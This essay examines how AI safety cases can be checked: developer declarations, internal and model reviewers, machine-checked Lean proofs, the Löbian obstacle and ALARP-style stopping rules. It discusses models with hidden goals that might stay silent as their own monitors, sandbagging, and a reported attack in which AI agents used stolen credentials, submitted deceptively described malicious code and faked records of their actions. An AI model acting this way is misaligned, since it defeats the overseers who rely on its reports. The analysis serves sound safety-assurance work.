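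The argument in Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage (2025) was partly circular. The company had audited Claude Opus 4 for dangerous goals, with generally reassuring results. It also used automated monitors, sometimes including Opus 4 itself, to watch how its staff used its coding tool. Because of the audit, Anthropic thought it very unlikely that Opus 4 would deliberately overlook clear misbehaviour. It then used both the audit and the monitoring as evidence that Opus 4 was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. But if Opus 4 had such goals and had hidden them from the audit, it might also have kept quiet as a monitor. A lack of warnings from Opus 4 was therefore weaker evidence than a lack of warnings from an unrelated monitor would have been.

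People audited a small share of the coding sessions, so the checking wasn't entirely circular. In the audit of Opus 4, Anthropic used an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to run or score many of the tests. Anthropic trusted the evaluator models mainly because people had spent dozens of hours reviewing their work. A direct test of Opus 4 as a monitor provided weaker evidence. Opus 4 consistently behaved well, but Anthropic conceded that the test often used "cartoonish attempts at misbehavior", which a model could easily recognise as a test.

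### What a declaration is worth

Suppose a board is 80% confident that a developer's safety case is sound, and the developer then declares that it is. With invented numbers, suppose the developer would make this declaration 98% of the time if the case were sound and 80% of the time if it were not. The board's confidence should then be

0.8 × 0.98 / (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.80) = 0.784 / 0.944,

or about 83%. The table keeps the 98% and varies how readily the developer would vouch for an unsound case.

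| Chance of declaring an unsound case sound | Board's confidence after a declaration | Board's confidence if the developer won't declare |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 83% | 29% |
| 50% | 89% | 14% |
| 10% | 98% | 8% |

An honest developer can belong in the second row. It may not know about the flaw, as Anthropic didn't know that its biological-weapons filters were off on its contractors' platforms. It may also want the case to succeed and, without meaning to, test the model on tasks that are unlikely to reveal a dangerous ability. Barrett and colleagues call writing a safety case an example of motivated reasoning, in which people work towards a conclusion they have already chosen. Repeating the declaration, or having five executives sign it, adds almost nothing if they all rely on the same staff.

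The last column shows why a developer's bad news is more convincing than its good news. A developer has little reason to invent a fault in its own product, so when Anthropic disclosed the gap in its filters, outsiders could be nearly certain the gap had existed. In the same August report, according to The Next Web, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". It attributed the change to uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, and repeated the higher rating when it released Claude Fable 5.1.

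Admissions like these also give a board some reason to move the developer down the table, since they show that it sometimes reports bad news. But a developer could confess to small faults so that people believe what it says about large ones, and it can admit only the faults it has found. The August report described another failure on the contractors' platforms, in which a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip, after this access had been possible for several weeks.

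Still, a developer knows far more about its system than anyone else, and some of that is hard to discover from outside. In the pilot report, Anthropic listed the safeguards it lacked. It estimated that automatic monitoring of most internal use, with the power to stop a model in rare cases, could cut the risks by more than a factor of ten. An outside reviewer would have struggled to make that estimate without knowing what the company already monitored.

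### Internal reviewers

A developer can make its own assurance more convincing by giving some of its staff the job of attacking it. Barrett and colleagues propose three rounds of criticism, first by the safety case's writers, then by experts from elsewhere in the company, and finally by outsiders. They compare this to a trial, in which the defence and the prosecution are biased in opposite directions. They also mention an outside review that found a missile defence system could launch by accident. One of those involved said the reviewers found this partly because they were not set on confirming that the system was safe.

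Anthropic had its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team challenge its 2025 pilot report. The team received the full report, including the passages withheld from the public, and Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote its review. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Samuel Bowman, the pilot report's lead author, says the team checked the facts, did its own analysis of many of the results and wrote what was in effect a critique. The team disagreed with some of the report's framing but agreed with its conclusion.

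Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, write that the internal review team and METR both endorsed the risk rating but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the reviews, though they didn't accept every criticism. By the end, Anthropic had substantially revised its account of how sabotage might happen. It had also changed how it trained models, partly to make their written reasoning a better guide to what they were doing. The report credits these changes to the drafting and both reviews together, so it isn't clear how much the internal team contributed.

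The team's endorsement is worth more than the company's declaration if the team would often refuse to endorse an unsound case. If it would endorse 90% of sound cases and 40% of unsound ones, its endorsement would raise the board's confidence in the case from 80% to 90%. The main worry is how often the team would endorse an unsound case, because its members work for the company and may want to see the model released. Anthropic published the critique and showed METR a draft of it, which would have made it harder to water down the critique unnoticed. METR also asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or anything it relied on.

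Even a candid internal team can share the company's mistakes, because insiders may not think to question what their colleagues take for granted. The pilot report's first account of the training pressure on models' written reasoning was wrong. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* quotes a passage attributing the error to internal miscommunications that "became clear only in response to questions from METR". The Stress-Testing team had access to the same information as the report's writers, but evidently nobody in the company had cleared up the confusion before METR asked.

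The team has continued this work. METR received a draft of the team's review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic gave METR the redacted text of the report on Claude Mythos Preview (METR, 2026).

### Language models as reviewers

A safety case can be too long for anyone to review properly. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions that one for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers of that much material may check the presentation more than the argument. Researchers have therefore used language models to write safety cases and similar arguments, and to think up defeaters for them.

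Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules, used the rules to write instructions, and had four language models follow them to review cases from healthcare, cars and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found and described some real problems, but they also made things up and wrote comments too general to be useful, so Yu and colleagues concluded that people were still needed.

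Today's models are much more capable than those four, so the result is a poor guide to how well a model would do now. The study rated the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. A board would want different measures, because a review could do well on all three and still miss the flaw that mattered.

Barrett and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to simulate a panel of 50 experts with titles such as "Economist - Macroeconomics". Each simulated expert estimated the probability of an event, saw a summary of the others' answers, and estimated again, for up to five rounds. Experts whose answers changed little counted more toward the final figure.

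The panel's first test was 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all about events whose outcomes became known only after the model's training data ended. This was a proper test because the panel's answers could be checked against what happened. Its probabilities matched how often the events happened more closely than the website's forecasts did. This success is limited. If 30% of the events happened, a forecaster who answered "30%" every time would match that frequency perfectly but wouldn't help anyone tell which events were more likely. Forecasting news events may also have little to do with judging a safety case.

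The panel then estimated how likely eight defeaters in a cyber safety case were to hold up. It put seven between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, that models scheme and get round attempts to train out their hidden abilities, at 19%. Repeating the exercise ten times changed the answers by only a few percentage points, but that doesn't show they were accurate, just as Roxanne can't show that her gauge is accurate by reading it ten times. The 50 experts were one model given different job titles, so they probably made similar mistakes. If the errors of any two had a correlation of 0.8, averaging all 50 would be about as good as averaging 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.8), or 1.2, independent experts.

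Anthropic had a much stronger model review part of its August 2026 Risk Report. The Next Web reports that it gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The model took 24 minutes. It began by pointing out that it was a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models, and it called the draft candid and largely faithful. It also made three criticisms:

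- One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, on which the report relied, had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked in.
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published a summary.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but said it had not had time to address the first two in more detail.

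Anyone who relies on the model's praise ("largely faithful") has to trust the model, but staff can check its criticisms by looking up whether the mechanism failed. A model that finds specific, checkable faults is therefore useful even to people who wouldn't trust its approval.

### AI agents in the OpenAI investigation

The outside investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had to trust AI analysis much more than they wanted to. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the attacking agents had exchanged. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, mostly to run analysis agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model.

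The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only parts of them. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Greenblatt, quoted in Mother Jones, described the output as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

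The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent that wrote this up didn't make clear that the change was malicious and its description deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the episode, it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because the attacker had obtained approval from the message board, meaning from the other attackers. Wijk calls the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

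Wijk and colleagues never caught the analysis agents lying, but doubted they would have noticed if the agents had lied. They thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes. But no small team could have read that much material in six days, so the realistic alternative was to know much less about the attack. Their main findings seem reasonably safe because they could read messages and passages of reasoning themselves, but their counts are less reliable. A search using GPT-5.6 Sol found faked records of an agent's actions in about 7% of the transcripts, but it missed several cases that the investigators found in other ways, so the true figure is probably higher.

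### When a model can check its own kind

A second review adds most when its result would be surprising if the claim were false. Barrett and colleagues give a formula for this, from Bloomfield and Rushby's method. If E₁ is the first review's approval and E₂ the second's, then E₂ multiplies confidence in the claim C by

P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

Suppose the board is 80% confident that a safety case is sound after one model has approved it, and that any second model would approve a sound case 95% of the time. A copy of the first model might also approve 90% of the unsound cases the first had approved, so its approval would raise the board's confidence only to 81%. A model with different weaknesses might approve 40% of them, so its approval would raise confidence to 90%.

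A checker's similarity to the model it checks matters more for some questions than for others. A copy of the model can usefully check whether a table adds up or a cited document exists, but it is a poor judge of whether the model has dangerous goals, because a copy that shared those goals would have a reason to approve. Sonnet 3.7 was a better choice than Opus 4 itself for helping to audit Opus 4, and it was an advantage that Anthropic had already observed Sonnet 3.7 in ordinary use. But Anthropic had trained both models by similar methods, so they may have shared some faults.

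A developer can measure these percentages rather than guess them, by comparing a checker's answers with answers from another source. Wijk and colleagues did this on a small scale. Their transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so they devised a method for estimating them. OpenAI then retrieved the times of 20 actions from its own records, and the investigators compared their estimates with the exact times.

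People can also recheck a model's verdicts by hand, but they have to include the cases it passed. After Anthropic found the gap in its filters, staff read 62 of the transcripts that Claude Sonnet 5 had flagged. Their review shows how often the model raised false alarms, but not how much it missed. Reading unflagged exchanges at random wouldn't help much, because a sample of any practical size would probably miss a few dangerous ones among 133 million.

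Planting known examples works better for rare problems. If staff hid 60 harmful conversations among the real ones and the model found them all, they could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in twenty harmful conversations of that kind. People should write the planted examples, since a model from the same family might plant only examples that the model being tested would catch.

Anthropic has run a test of this kind on its audits. An auditor, a person working with an AI agent, examined three bad models and two harmless ones and classified all five correctly. An auditor who caught only half of such bad models would still catch all three one time in eight.

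## Machine-checked proof and what it leaves to trust

Human auditors and AI reviewers both need skill to judge a model. Checking a mathematical proof takes very little skill if the author has written out every step, because a simple program can confirm that each line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. If any kind of check can end the regress of assurance, it is probably this one.

### Proof kernels

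A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking such proofs. AI models now mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created at Microsoft more than a decade ago. Most of Lean helps the author by suggesting steps, filling gaps and looking up known results. A much smaller part, the kernel, checks whether the finished proof is valid. A bug elsewhere usually just produces a proof that the kernel rejects, so anyone relying on a theorem can concentrate on the kernel. The kernel is the core of Lean's trusted base, the parts of a checking process that people have to rely on but that the process itself doesn't check.

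Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Similarly, someone writing a proof has to choose each step from countless possibilities, while the kernel checks only the step chosen. Mathlib, the Lean community's library of proved mathematics, took many people years to write. On Lean Kernel Arena, a site that tests proof checkers, the official kernel checks all of it in about 34 minutes of processor time, and the fastest checker takes about one minute.

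Using the kernel to check a proof doesn't require trusting the author either, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on the author's honesty. METR, by contrast, had to assume that Anthropic was answering its questions in good faith.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero, has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof and the formal statement of the hypothesis as correct the next day.

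Dozens of people rebuilt the library and got the same proof file, according to TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*. Several checkers then verified an inert copy of the proof, so that no malicious code in the original files could interfere with them. One of these checkers, nanoda, is a separate kernel written in a different programming language. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Alpöge and Claude had therefore not added an extra assumption.

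The communities also had to check that the proof proved the right statement. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, shows how a reader could be fooled. He tells Lean that "+" means multiplication, then proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel is right to accept this, since 1 × 0 is 0, but the theorem looks like a statement about addition. For the Riemann hypothesis, the checkers could compare Alpöge's statement with one already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the Mathlib statement the year before, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

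Anyone who accepts the result still has to trust several things:

- Lean's logic is consistent, meaning that nobody can use it to prove a contradiction.
- At least one of the checkers worked properly on this proof, as did the compiler and the processor that ran it.
- Mathlib's definitions of numbers, functions and so on match what mathematicians mean by those words.
- The people who reported the checks really carried them out.

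A doubter can deal with the last of these by downloading the files and running a checker. Loeffler and Stoll also provided good evidence for the definitions by using them to prove well-known theorems about primes. Those proofs would probably have failed if the definitions had been wrong.

### When a checker is wrong

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* considers whether it is circular to have one computer check another's work. It answers that Lean and Claude are very different kinds of software, and that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. The second point is usually true, but four months before the Riemann proof, two kernels accepted a false theorem.

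The theorem concerned the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, or tripled and increased by one when odd. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" produced with AI assistance. In an account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's developers explained that the official kernel failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition, so it missed a faulty expression in the proof. The version of nanoda from a week earlier did check that part, but accepted the expression because of an unrelated bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its programmers had copied that part of the kernel's design.

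If two kernels fail independently, each on one proof in a million, both would accept an unintentional mistake about once in a trillion proofs. But an AI model that is trying hard to get a proof accepted may search for cases where both fail. Kumar thought it was a coincidence that nanoda's bug had been discovered so recently, but could not rule out that the model had seen the report of it.

Running the same kernel twice does not protect against this. In another 2026 bug, described in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, the official kernel generated a faulty rule, then generated it again when it rechecked the proof. Kernels that derived the rule independently rejected the proof.

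A flaw outside the kernel can also mislead people. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that earned Lean's blue tick because of a bug in how Lean cuts up strings of text. Someone who relies on the tick is therefore trusting more than the kernel.

Lean's developers fixed the kernel bugs before November. By the end of that month, Lean Kernel Arena listed 36 checkers, some of them versions of the same program, and tested them on 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel rejected all 97. Six of the others accepted the same invalid proof, so separately written kernels can still make the same mistake. But these bugs give little reason to doubt the Riemann proof, which passed several current checkers with different designs. Two of those checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect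 proof.

### Gödel and Löb

Two theorems, by Kurt Gödel (1931) and Martin Löb (1955), place strict limits on a system's ability to prove its own reliability.

Let T be a formal theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules for drawing conclusions from them. Write T ⊢ P for "T proves P". Gödel showed how to express facts about proofs as statements of arithmetic, so let □P be the arithmetical statement that T proves P. Let ⊥ be a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. The theorems apply if a computer program could list T's axioms, T contains enough basic arithmetic, and three conditions hold for all statements P and Q:

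1. If T ⊢ P, then T ⊢ □P.
2. T ⊢ □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
3. T ⊢ □P → □□P.

In words, T can confirm its own proofs, knows that it can combine them, and knows that it can confirm them. The theorems are:

- Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if T is consistent, T does not prove ¬□⊥, the statement that T is consistent.
- Löb's theorem: if T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

The formula □P → P means that if T proves P, then P is true. To prove its own soundness, T would have to prove this formula for every P. But by Löb's theorem, T can prove it only for statements it already proves. If T proved it for every P, including the contradiction ⊥, T would therefore prove ⊥. Gödel's theorem is the special case in which P is ⊥, because □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥.

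Löb's proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself. Gödel's methods guarantee an S for which T proves S ↔ (□S → P), so S amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then P". The proof assumes that T proves □P → P.

1. If T proves S, then T proves □S → P, because the two are equivalent. T also proves □S, so it proves P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T ⊢ □S → □P.
2. Combining this with □P → P gives T ⊢ □S → P.
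3. But □S → P is equivalent to S, so T ⊢ S, and therefore T ⊢ □S.
4. From steps 2 and 3, T ⊢ P.

Even if T proved its own consistency, the proof would not be reassuring. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that it is consistent, and a consistent theory of this kind never proves its own consistency. On Rushby's measure, such a proof would score (0 − 1) / (0 + 1), or −1, as evidence that T is consistent.

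### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem prevents one system from checking another. Ordinary set theory proves that basic arithmetic is consistent. Gerhard Gentzen proved the same thing in 1936 from assumptions that are weaker than arithmetic in most ways and stronger in one. In 2019, Mario Carneiro showed that the logic of an earlier version of Lean is consistent if set theory with added axioms about certain very large infinite sets is consistent. The formal proofs about con-leche and con-ron must likewise assume something that the checkers' own logic can't prove, unless that logic is inconsistent.

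Someone can then ask what shows that the stronger system is consistent. A still stronger system could prove it, but the same question would apply to that system, so in this narrow sense there is a regress of assurance. Mathematicians trust set theory partly because its axioms seem true and partly because a century of heavy use has not produced a contradiction, not because a stronger theory proves it consistent. A foundationalist would stop the regress at reasons like these, which include a track record.

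The theorems have even less to do with ordinary safety cases. A board that is 95% confident that a chat assistant is safe hasn't derived this from axioms, and doesn't need to prove that its own reasoning can never go wrong. So Gödel's theorem doesn't support premise 4 of the regress argument, that a check justifies nothing until it has passed a further check. It doesn't even stop Lean from establishing the Riemann hypothesis, because a proof can be correct without the system also proving that all its proofs are correct.

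### The Löbian obstacle

The theorems do create a problem for an agent that requires proof before it acts. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They imagined an AI system that may build its own successor, and asked when the system could approve a successor that reasons the same way.

Suppose the first agent takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe, and the successor would follow the same rule with the same T. The first agent knows that if the successor takes an action b, then T proves that b is safe. To approve the successor, it needs to conclude that b *is* safe. T would therefore have to prove □(b is safe) → (b is safe) for every action b the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that T already proves safe. The first agent would have to prove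 the successor's possible actions safe one at a time, which defeats the purpose of building a successor to handle situations its maker didn't foresee.

The agent could instead build a successor that uses a weaker theory, which T can prove sound. But if it starts five steps above the weakest acceptable theory, it can have only five generations of descendants, each able to prove less than the one before. This is odd because the agent trusts T enough to act on it but must reject a copy of itself for using T.

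Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but thought they only partly solved the underlying puzzle. Giving up certainty also helps. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and colleagues constructed a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns to trust its own later probabilities. Today's developers don't demand proof before they train a new model, so the obstacle doesn't stop them. It would matter if someone tried to build a system that was safe because it never acted without a proof.

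### Trusting the compiler

A kernel is also a computer program, and a compiler translates the source code that people read into the machine code that the computer runs. In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how a compiler could insert malicious code into a program whose source code contains none.

Suppose an attacker changes a compiler so that whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would find the trick. So the attacker adds a second trick, which makes the compiler insert both tricks whenever it translates a compiler. After translating this version once, the attacker deletes both tricks from the source, but they remain in the compiler's machine code. When someone uses that compiler to translate the clean source, the result is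 another corrupted compiler. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code "that you did not totally create yourself."

Taken literally, this would rule out nearly all software, since hardly anyone builds their own compiler and processor. In 2005, David Wheeler proposed a practical test that he called diverse double-compiling. Suppose the tester suspects compiler A and has its source code.

1. Translate A's source with an unrelated compiler, B. The result has different machine code from A, but it should behave as A's source says.
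2. Translate A's source again, using the compiler from step 1.
3. Compare the result with A, bit by bit.

If A is uncorrupted and was used to translate its own source, the two should be identical, because each was made by a compiler built from A's source translating that same source. If A contains Thompson's tricks, they will differ, unless B has been corrupted in a matching way. In his 2009 dissertation, Wheeler used the method to expose a deliberately corrupted compiler and to confirm that a widely used one matched its source.

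The test assumes that B does not contain the same tricks as A, or others that would produce the same result. B can be slow, or even corrupted in some unrelated way. The source must also always translate to exactly the same machine code, and the tester needs a trustworthy way to compare the files. Even then, a match shows only that A corresponds to its source, so A will pass even if the source openly contains a secret password.

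Wheeler's answer to Thompson is much like the Lean community's answer to a faulty kernel. Both make an attacker corrupt several unrelated components in ways that agree, which is harder than corrupting one, though no component is beyond suspicion. As with two reviewers of a safety case, this works only if the components really are unrelated.

### From theorem to deployed system

All of this concerns whether a proof establishes its formal statement. For a safety case, someone also has to decide whether the formal statement captures what people mean by "safe", and whether its assumptions about the world are true.

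| | The Riemann hypothesis | "The chat assistant gives attackers no material help" |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Mathematicians agree on a definition of every term | Someone has to choose what counts as "material help" |
| Facts about the world | None needed | Attackers' skills, tools and methods |
| Passage of time | Makes no difference | New methods of attack may make it false |
| Evidence | A proof from axioms | Trials with volunteers on sample exercises |

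Even a simple formal statement can leave out a lot. In slides from Lean (2026), the statement to prove about a compression program is that, for any data up to a size limit, compressing and then decompressing it returns the original. This guarantee is useful, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it, without saving any space. Someone would have to add a requirement that the compressed files be smaller, at least for typical data, and define "typical".

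A researcher attacked software that had been proved correct in Lean and found two bugs, both outside the proved code. One let an attacker make the program stop working, and nobody had written a requirement against that. The other was in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof assumed was correct.

The assumptions about an AI company's systems can fail in the same way. If Anthropic's description of its system had left out its contractors' platforms, it could have proved that every request passed through its biological-weapons filters and still missed the gap on those platforms.

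Several companies are trying to prove properties of ordinary software with AI. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that startups including &Truth and Axiom, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, want to use Lean to eliminate the flaws that attackers exploit. Verifying a program by hand can take experts years, and the companies hope to cut this to hours or days. People first have to write down how the program should behave, and Metz points out that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong. Still, this work could strengthen the parts of an AI safety case that depend on ordinary software with fairly clear requirements, such as the access controls around a model.

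Proving something about the model itself is harder. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues verified properties of small neural networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. They proved, for instance, that one network would always advise a sharp right turn if another aircraft was close and approaching from the left, within stated ranges of distance, speed and angle. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and took only a handful of measurements as input, so the researchers could state exactly what it should do. Nobody has a similarly exact rule for which of a chat assistant's answers would help an attacker.

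Proofs about networks also depend on how accurately they describe the computer. Many treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them, so even a correct proof can be about a slightly different network from the one the computer runs. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used these rounding errors to construct images that a supposedly verified network misclassified.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proves lower limits on how often a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, correctly picks the largest of a few numbers. The proofs were shorter when the researchers understood more about how the network worked, so progress in proving things about large models may depend on progress in understanding them.

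The most ambitious proposal is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues. They would combine a mathematical model of the world, a formal specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm. The proof would be relative to the world model. For a chemical plant, engineers could base that model on well-tested physics and check it against measurements. For a chat assistant, the model would have to predict what people do with the answers, including people looking for something the modelers missed.

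If such a proof existed, a board could have reviewers examine the specification and the model of the world instead of looking for gaps in the reasoning. They would need the usual evidence for this, such as trials, records of past incidents and the judgement of people who know how attackers work.

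## When further checking can stop

A board could always ask for more trials, records and expert advice, however good its evidence already is. The practical reply to the regress is that the board needs only enough support for the decision in front of it, not certainty. How much is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it.

### Rigour in proportion to harm

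People check a system more thoroughly when its failure could do more harm. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) illustrate this with figures they describe as speculative. Weak assurance might support a claim of no more than one serious failure in 1,000 hours, and modest assurance one in a million. Airliners need strong assurance that fatal accidents happen no more than about once in a billion hours, and existential risks from AI might call for a limit of one in a trillion.

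Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that critical systems need different methods of development and justification, and that applying everyday methods more carefully isn't enough. They also want evaluators to consider both how critical the system is and how critical the decision is. The criticality of the decision depends on how much harm could happen before anyone noticed it was wrong, and on whether people could recover.

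The chat assistant's developer could try the model out on fifty employees, offer it on the website, or publish its weights, the numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download. The developer can end the trial in a minute and can take the website down, though users will remember what they learned from the model. Nobody can take back published weights, so publishing them requires much stronger evidence than the other two options, even though the model is the same.

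### The value of one more check

In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 safety cases are flawed, and each reviewer catches 70% of the flawed ones. After one review, 860 cases have passed, of which 60 are flawed. The board can decide whether to pay for a second review by comparing the price with the loss the review would prevent.

Suppose a flawed deployment costs 1,000 units, a review costs 12, and catching a flaw avoids the whole loss. An independent second reviewer would catch 42 of the 60 flawed cases, so her review is worth, on average,

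(42 / 860) × 1,000 = 48.8 units.

The table gives the value of each review if the reviewers' mistakes are independent, and if all reviewers miss the same 50 flawed cases.

| Review | Value, independent reviewers | Value, common blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| First | 140 | 140 |
| Second | 48.8 | 10.9 |
| Third | 15.4 | 0.7 |
| Fourth | 4.7 | Less than 0.1 |

With independent reviewers, the board should stop after three reviews, when fewer than 1% of the cases that have passed are flawed. With the blind spot, the board should stop after one, because a second review of the same kind isn't worth doing. But 7% of the cases that have passed are still flawed at that point, so the decision to stop doesn't show that a case is sound.

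A different kind of check may still be worth paying for. If an engineer inspected the system directly and found half of the 50 flaws that every reviewer misses, her inspection would be worth 29 units. It would be worth buying even at twice the reviewer's fee.

The board usually won't know which column applies. If it thinks the two are equally likely, a second review is worth about 30 units, so the board should commission it. Higher stakes also justify more checking, but not always many more reviews of the same kind. If a flawed deployment cost 10,000 units, the board should commission five independent reviews. With the blind spot, it should commission only two, and about 6% of the cases that passed would still be flawed.

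Deciding to stop checking is also separate from deciding to release. A 7% chance of losing 1,000 units is an expected loss of 70 units, so releasing the system makes sense only if the expected benefits exceed that. Otherwise, the board should stop paying for reviews and keep the system off the market.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British law favours safety in this weighing. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for workplace safety, expects operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the definition from a 1949 judgment, Edwards v National Coal Board. An owner may leave out a safety measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between a small risk and the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. In HSE's extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five staff from bruised knees would be grossly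 disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

An operator may therefore have to take a measure that costs more than its benefits are worth. HSE has no formula for how much more, but it lists some rules of thumb. For risks to workers, its nuclear inspectors started from a factor of up to 3, so costs could be up to three times the benefits. For the public, they used a factor of 2 for low risks and 10 for high ones.

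HSE is referring to safety measures rather than reviews of documents, but a review that leads a developer to fix a flaw also reduces risk. If the reviewers are independent, the fourth review costs 2.6 times its value, the fifth 8.5 times and the sixth 28 times. The developer would therefore stop after three reviews under a factor of 2, after four under a factor of 3, and after five under a factor of 10. If the reviewers share the blind spot, the second review costs 1.1 times its value, so the developer would have to pay for it under any of these factors.

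HSE warns that such a calculation can't be the only argument, and wants operators to vary their assumptions to see whether the answer changes. Here, with a factor of 2, the answer changes from three reviews to four if reviewers catch 60% of flawed cases instead of 70%.

ALARP allows some risk to remain, and HSE accepts that even a risk an operator has properly controlled will sometimes cause harm. A board can use this standard to judge residual doubts. Suppose the chat assistant's developer puts the chance of dangerous sandbagging at 1%, for an expected loss of 10 units. Another test would detect the sandbagging half the time, so it would reduce the expected loss by 5 units, but it would cost 60. The board could reasonably accept the doubt and record the estimate and the reason. It should reconsider if the estimate rises or someone invents a cheaper test.

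There is also an upper limit on acceptable risk, however expensive the risk would be to reduce. HSE ordinarily sets this limit at about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for the benefit of others.

Some critics think British regulators demand too much. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, by a government taskforce, found that regulators often make costly decisions out of proportion to the risk, and that Britain has become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. It recommended that the government set the standard for tolerable risk, and that operators go back to writing safety cases for their own use rather than as paperwork for regulators. The law firm Burges Salmon, which had lobbied for the change, says the taskforce also adopted the firm's proposal to replace the test of gross disproportion with a test of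 what is proportionate. The government replied to the review by telling the UK Parliament that it would set up an expert panel on the framework for tolerable risk.

Excessive checking can also cause deaths, for instance if it delays a reactor that would have replaced a coal power station. An AI developer in a hurry to release its next model seems more likely to check too little than too much.

### What failure-free testing can show

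All of this assumes that the board can become confident enough if it is willing to put enough resources into checking, but for catastrophic harm, the evidence it needs may be impossible to get.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined how much a tester can conclude from a system that hasn't failed. Suppose the tester starts with no idea how often the system fails, and conditions stay the same. After n hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another m hours without one is

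n / (n + m).

After a thousand hours without a failure, there is therefore a 50% chance of running another thousand without one, but only a 9% chance of running another 10,000. All the airliners of one modern type may together fly for around a billion hours. Engineers relying on tests alone would have to run the control software for a billion hours without a failure, or about 115,000 years, to be 50% confident that it would never fail catastrophically in that much flying.

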